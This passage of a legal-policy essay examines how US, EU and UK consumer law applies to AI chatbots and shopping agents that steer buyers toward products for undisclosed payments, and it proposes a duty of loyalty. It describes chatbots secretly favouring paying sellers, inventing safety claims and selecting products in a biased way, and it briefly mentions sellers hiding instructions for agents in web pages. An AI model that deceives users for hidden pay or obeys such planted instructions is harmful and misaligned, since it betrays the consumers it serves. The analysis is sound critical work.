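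Providers also rely on disclaimers. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI's terms for American users have also limited its liability to $100 or what the user paid over the previous year, whichever is greater. Courts don't always enforce such limits after a physical injury.

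A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes shouldn't protect a provider that hides a manufacturer's payment for a recommendation. A buyer who reads the warning knows to watch for errors, but it gives her no reason to suspect that the manufacturer paid.

### Undisclosed payment in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal law against deceiving consumers. Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and it matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

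Wu and colleagues based their tests of AI advertising partly on the FTC's positions. One is that a ranking is deceptive if it appears objective but depends on undisclosed payments. Others concern hidden fees, unfair price comparisons, and repeated prompts that wear people down. An AI evaluator also can't safely wait to disclose a heater's drawbacks until the buyer has chosen it.

The FTC has acted on these grounds against LendEDU, a human-run site that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU told readers that payments didn't affect its ratings, but the FTC alleged that it sold higher positions to lenders. In 2020, LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. OpenAI makes a similar promise of "answer independence." If OpenAI broke that promise, the FTC could treat the promise itself as the deception, without having to show that any recommended product was bad. The FTC would have a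 harder case against a provider that had promised nothing.

Since October 2024, a separate FTC rule has banned fake reviews, including AI-written ones, with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. It also bars a business from presenting a review site it controls as independent. The rule would apply to a heater manufacturer that planted reviews from invented customers for the chatbot to find. It probably wouldn't apply to the chatbot's own recommendation, which doesn't claim to describe a customer's experience.

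The heater buyer can't sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce it. Many state consumer laws do allow private suits, though she may have to show a loss. Protection that depends on a regulator can also change with policy. In 2024 the FTC issued an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could generate fake reviews, but in December 2025 it set the order aside, calling it an unjustified burden on AI.

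### The European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that don't disclose when a company has paid for a higher ranking. Sites that compare different sellers' products generally also have to explain the main factors behind their rankings. It's debatable whether a chatbot's paragraph about heaters counts as a search result, but hiding the $15 could still be a misleading omission. A buyer harmed by an unfair practice can seek compensation under the directive, but not under the FTC Act.

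For the burn itself, she could claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, explicitly including software, without proof of fault. If she has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect if one seems likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A warehouse company that stores and ships the heater may be liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative inside it.

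The new directive probably doesn't cover pure advice. Its introductory text excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. The EU's top court had already ruled in 2021 that bad advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction.

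The heater buyer would have to argue that the recommendation software malfunctioned, for instance by failing to check a recall list it was designed to check. She couldn't easily win by arguing that its conclusion was wrong. The directive doesn't help if she overpaid by $300 for a mattress on the chatbot's advice, because it covers injuries and damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses.

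The AI Act adds little. It requires providers to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, a duty due to apply from August 2026, but not to reveal who paid for its advice. It also bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to cause significant harm. That ban might cover a physical injury such as a burn, but is unlikely to cover overpaying for a mattress. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the Act's obligations for most consumer chatbots as minimal. The Commission has also withdrawn the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims.

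European courts may still hold a provider responsible for its AI's false statements. In 2026 a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google, whose search summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. Techdirt reports that the court treated the summary as Google's own content, partly because the AI had drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The heater buyer could make a similar argument about a safety feature that the chatbot invented, but this argument would help her less if all the chatbot's statements were true.

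### Rules for agents that buy

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed in November 2026, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the substance of the directive, which already applies to companies outside the EU that target consumers there.

The proposal also adds rules for software that can make contracts for its user. On first use, the user would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. For example, she could ask the software to check with her about anything above $50. According to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the definition of this software isn't tied to the AI Act's definition of AI, so it may include simple tools that follow fixed rules.

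If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has any other conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation, even if the user had chosen not to confirm anything. The law firm William Fry points out in *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026) that an agent funded by commissions would therefore need confirmation for purchases that a subscription-funded agent could make alone.

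This gives providers a strong reason to avoid commissions, since the main attraction of a shopping agent is that it doesn't keep asking. But constant requests could train people to click yes. If an agent makes 200 small purchases a year and has a conflict of interest in 60 of them, its user gets more than one request a week. In the e-book experiment, labels and a warning reduced sponsored choices only slightly, if at all.

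The heater buyer asked for a recommendation and made the purchase herself, so a chatbot that can't make contracts seems to fall outside these rules, although general bans on misleading practices would still apply. The rules for agents also exclude financial services, where bad advice is especially hard to spot.

Christoph Busch, quoted in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), thinks the proposal fills a gap, since neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act regulates AI agents that make purchases. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would adequately protect people who use AI agents.

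In CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch found that existing EU rules give little guidance on how to divide the loss between the buyer, the agent's provider and the seller when an agent buys the wrong thing. EU law also protects people from manipulative web pages but doesn't give equivalent protection to the agents that shop for them. A seller that hides instructions for the agent in a page may therefore mislead the buyer in a way lawmakers didn't anticipate.

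The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on the text. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the text would apply 12 months after it enters into force, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover in some cross-border cases.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can already fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) holds a business responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. This is the principle from Moffatt's case, but here a regulator can enforce it.

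In one of the CMA's examples, which is close to an AI evaluator, a business uses an agent to ask customers what they want and find the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects the business to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranked the results and any links it has with suppliers. The guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). But the law it interprets is, and Ashurst's *Free agent?* explains that the CMA can impose fines itself. British law also stops a business from using its terms to escape liability for injuries caused by its negligence.

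Even a fine of 10% of turnover may be too small to deter steering. In the earlier example, a provider gained $10 per user from steering and expected to lose $4 in future business. If its revenue is $40 per user, the maximum fine is $4. With a 20% chance of exposure, that adds only 0.2 × $4 = $0.80 to its expected loss. The fine would have to be $30 per user to cancel the profit from steering. For a company such as Google, the maximum fine is larger relative to that profit, because the cap applies to worldwide turnover, most of which comes from other businesses.

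### True statements, biased selection

Existing law works best when the chatbot writes something false. It becomes less useful as the bias moves from the statements to the choice of what to include:

| What the chatbot does | Would existing law reach it? |
|---|---|
| Invents a safety certificate for the heater | Yes, as a false statement |
| Promises that payments don't affect its advice, when they do | Yes, as a false statement |
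| Doesn't mention the $15 payment | Usually, as a misleading omission |
| Leaves out a recall notice | Probably, if the provider should have known |
| Praises the heater and describes a safer one in half a sentence | Doubtful |
| Asks about the buyer's budget but not about safety | Doubtful |

The doubtful cases resemble what the chatbots did in the e-book and headphone experiments. Zac and Gal argue that consumer law traditionally looks for false claims, omissions and identifiable advertising, while AI evaluators influence people by choosing which products to show and how to describe them. The FTC Act is broader, banning unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, and the Digital Fairness Act would ban online interfaces likely to manipulate consumers or materially distort their behavior. A regulator would still have to show that the selection was biased.

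An individual buyer also has to show that the bias affected her. In most civil cases she must prove her claim to be more likely than not. Suppose the chatbot recommends the heater in 30% of similar conversations with the payment in place and would do so in 10% without it. Assuming the payment never puts the chatbot off the heater, the chance that it caused this particular recommendation is

(0.30 − 0.10) / 0.30 ≈ 67%

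So she could win on this point. But if the payment raises the rate from 10% to only 12%, the chance that it caused her recommendation is about 17%, and she loses, as would everyone else who got the recommendation. Over a million conversations, the payment would cause 20,000 extra recommendations, but none of the 120,000 people told to buy the heater could prove that theirs was one of them.

A provider can therefore avoid most private claims by keeping its bias small. A regulator could still act on the bias's total effect across consumers, but it would need to know how often the AI would recommend the product without the payment, which only the provider can easily measure.

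### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want to require AI providers to be loyal to their users, just as lawyers and trustees must put their clients' interests first. Zac and Gal think similar duties for AI evaluators deserve serious consideration.

Courts are starting to see shopping agents as acting for their users. According to William Fry, the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, that the user who directs a shopping agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under a US computer crime law. The ruling interprets a law about computer access, so it creates no duty to the user. But if an agent shops in the user's name, it seems reasonable to expect it not to work secretly for the seller.

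A duty of loyalty would forbid the AI provider from taking the $15 without the buyer's informed consent. It would also forbid training the chatbot to favor products that pay commissions, or using what the provider knows about the buyer against her, such as by showing more expensive heaters to someone who mentions a sick child. The duty wouldn't require the advice to be right. A provider that honestly recommended a heater with an undetectable fault would not have breached it, and the buyer would need a separate claim that the provider had been careless.

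The main advantage of treating an AI evaluator's provider as the consumer's agent is that the consumer would have less to prove than under existing law. Under the traditional rule, an agent who takes a secret commission breaches their duty even if the advice was good and the client lost nothing, so the consumer would need only evidence of the payment, perhaps from a contract or the manufacturer's accounts. Bias without a payment would be harder to show, but a court could order the provider to disclose its system prompts and what it rewarded in training, or to submit to an independent audit.

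A disloyal agent normally has to hand over its secret profit, but that would be too little to deter a provider that is rarely caught. If the chance of exposure is 20%, a provider that makes a secret profit of $1.5 million on 100,000 heaters expects to give back $300,000. Leaving aside lost users, the penalty would have to be more than five times the profit, or $7.5 million, to make the scheme unprofitable.

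The most common objection to a duty of loyalty is that it is too vague. Two heaters may differ in price, noise and safety, and a loyal adviser could reasonably recommend either. It's unclear whether a marketplace's assistant would be disloyal if it recommended only what the marketplace sells. Providers that feared lawsuits might recommend famous brands because those recommendations are easier to defend in court, which would hurt good new brands. A narrow ban on undisclosed payments avoids most of these problems, but it would miss a provider that favored its own products, or whose model learned to prefer profitable ones without anyone paying for a particular sale.

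Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, raise a deeper objection to proposals of this kind for social media companies. If a company depends on advertising revenue, its directors' duty to shareholders conflicts with loyalty to users. They doubt that a legal duty to users can resolve this conflict while the business model stays the same. The objection applies well to a free chatbot that earns commissions, but less well to one funded by subscriptions.

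Strict rules could also take advice away from people who won't pay for it. The UK banned commissions on new retail investment advice from the end of 2012, and a government-backed review in 2016 found that advice was often too expensive for people with small sums to invest. An AI answer costs far less to produce than an hour with a financial adviser, so a ban on commissions for AI recommendations might do less damage. But somebody would still have to pay for the answers, and PSE Consulting's survey suggests that most people who shop with AI would not.
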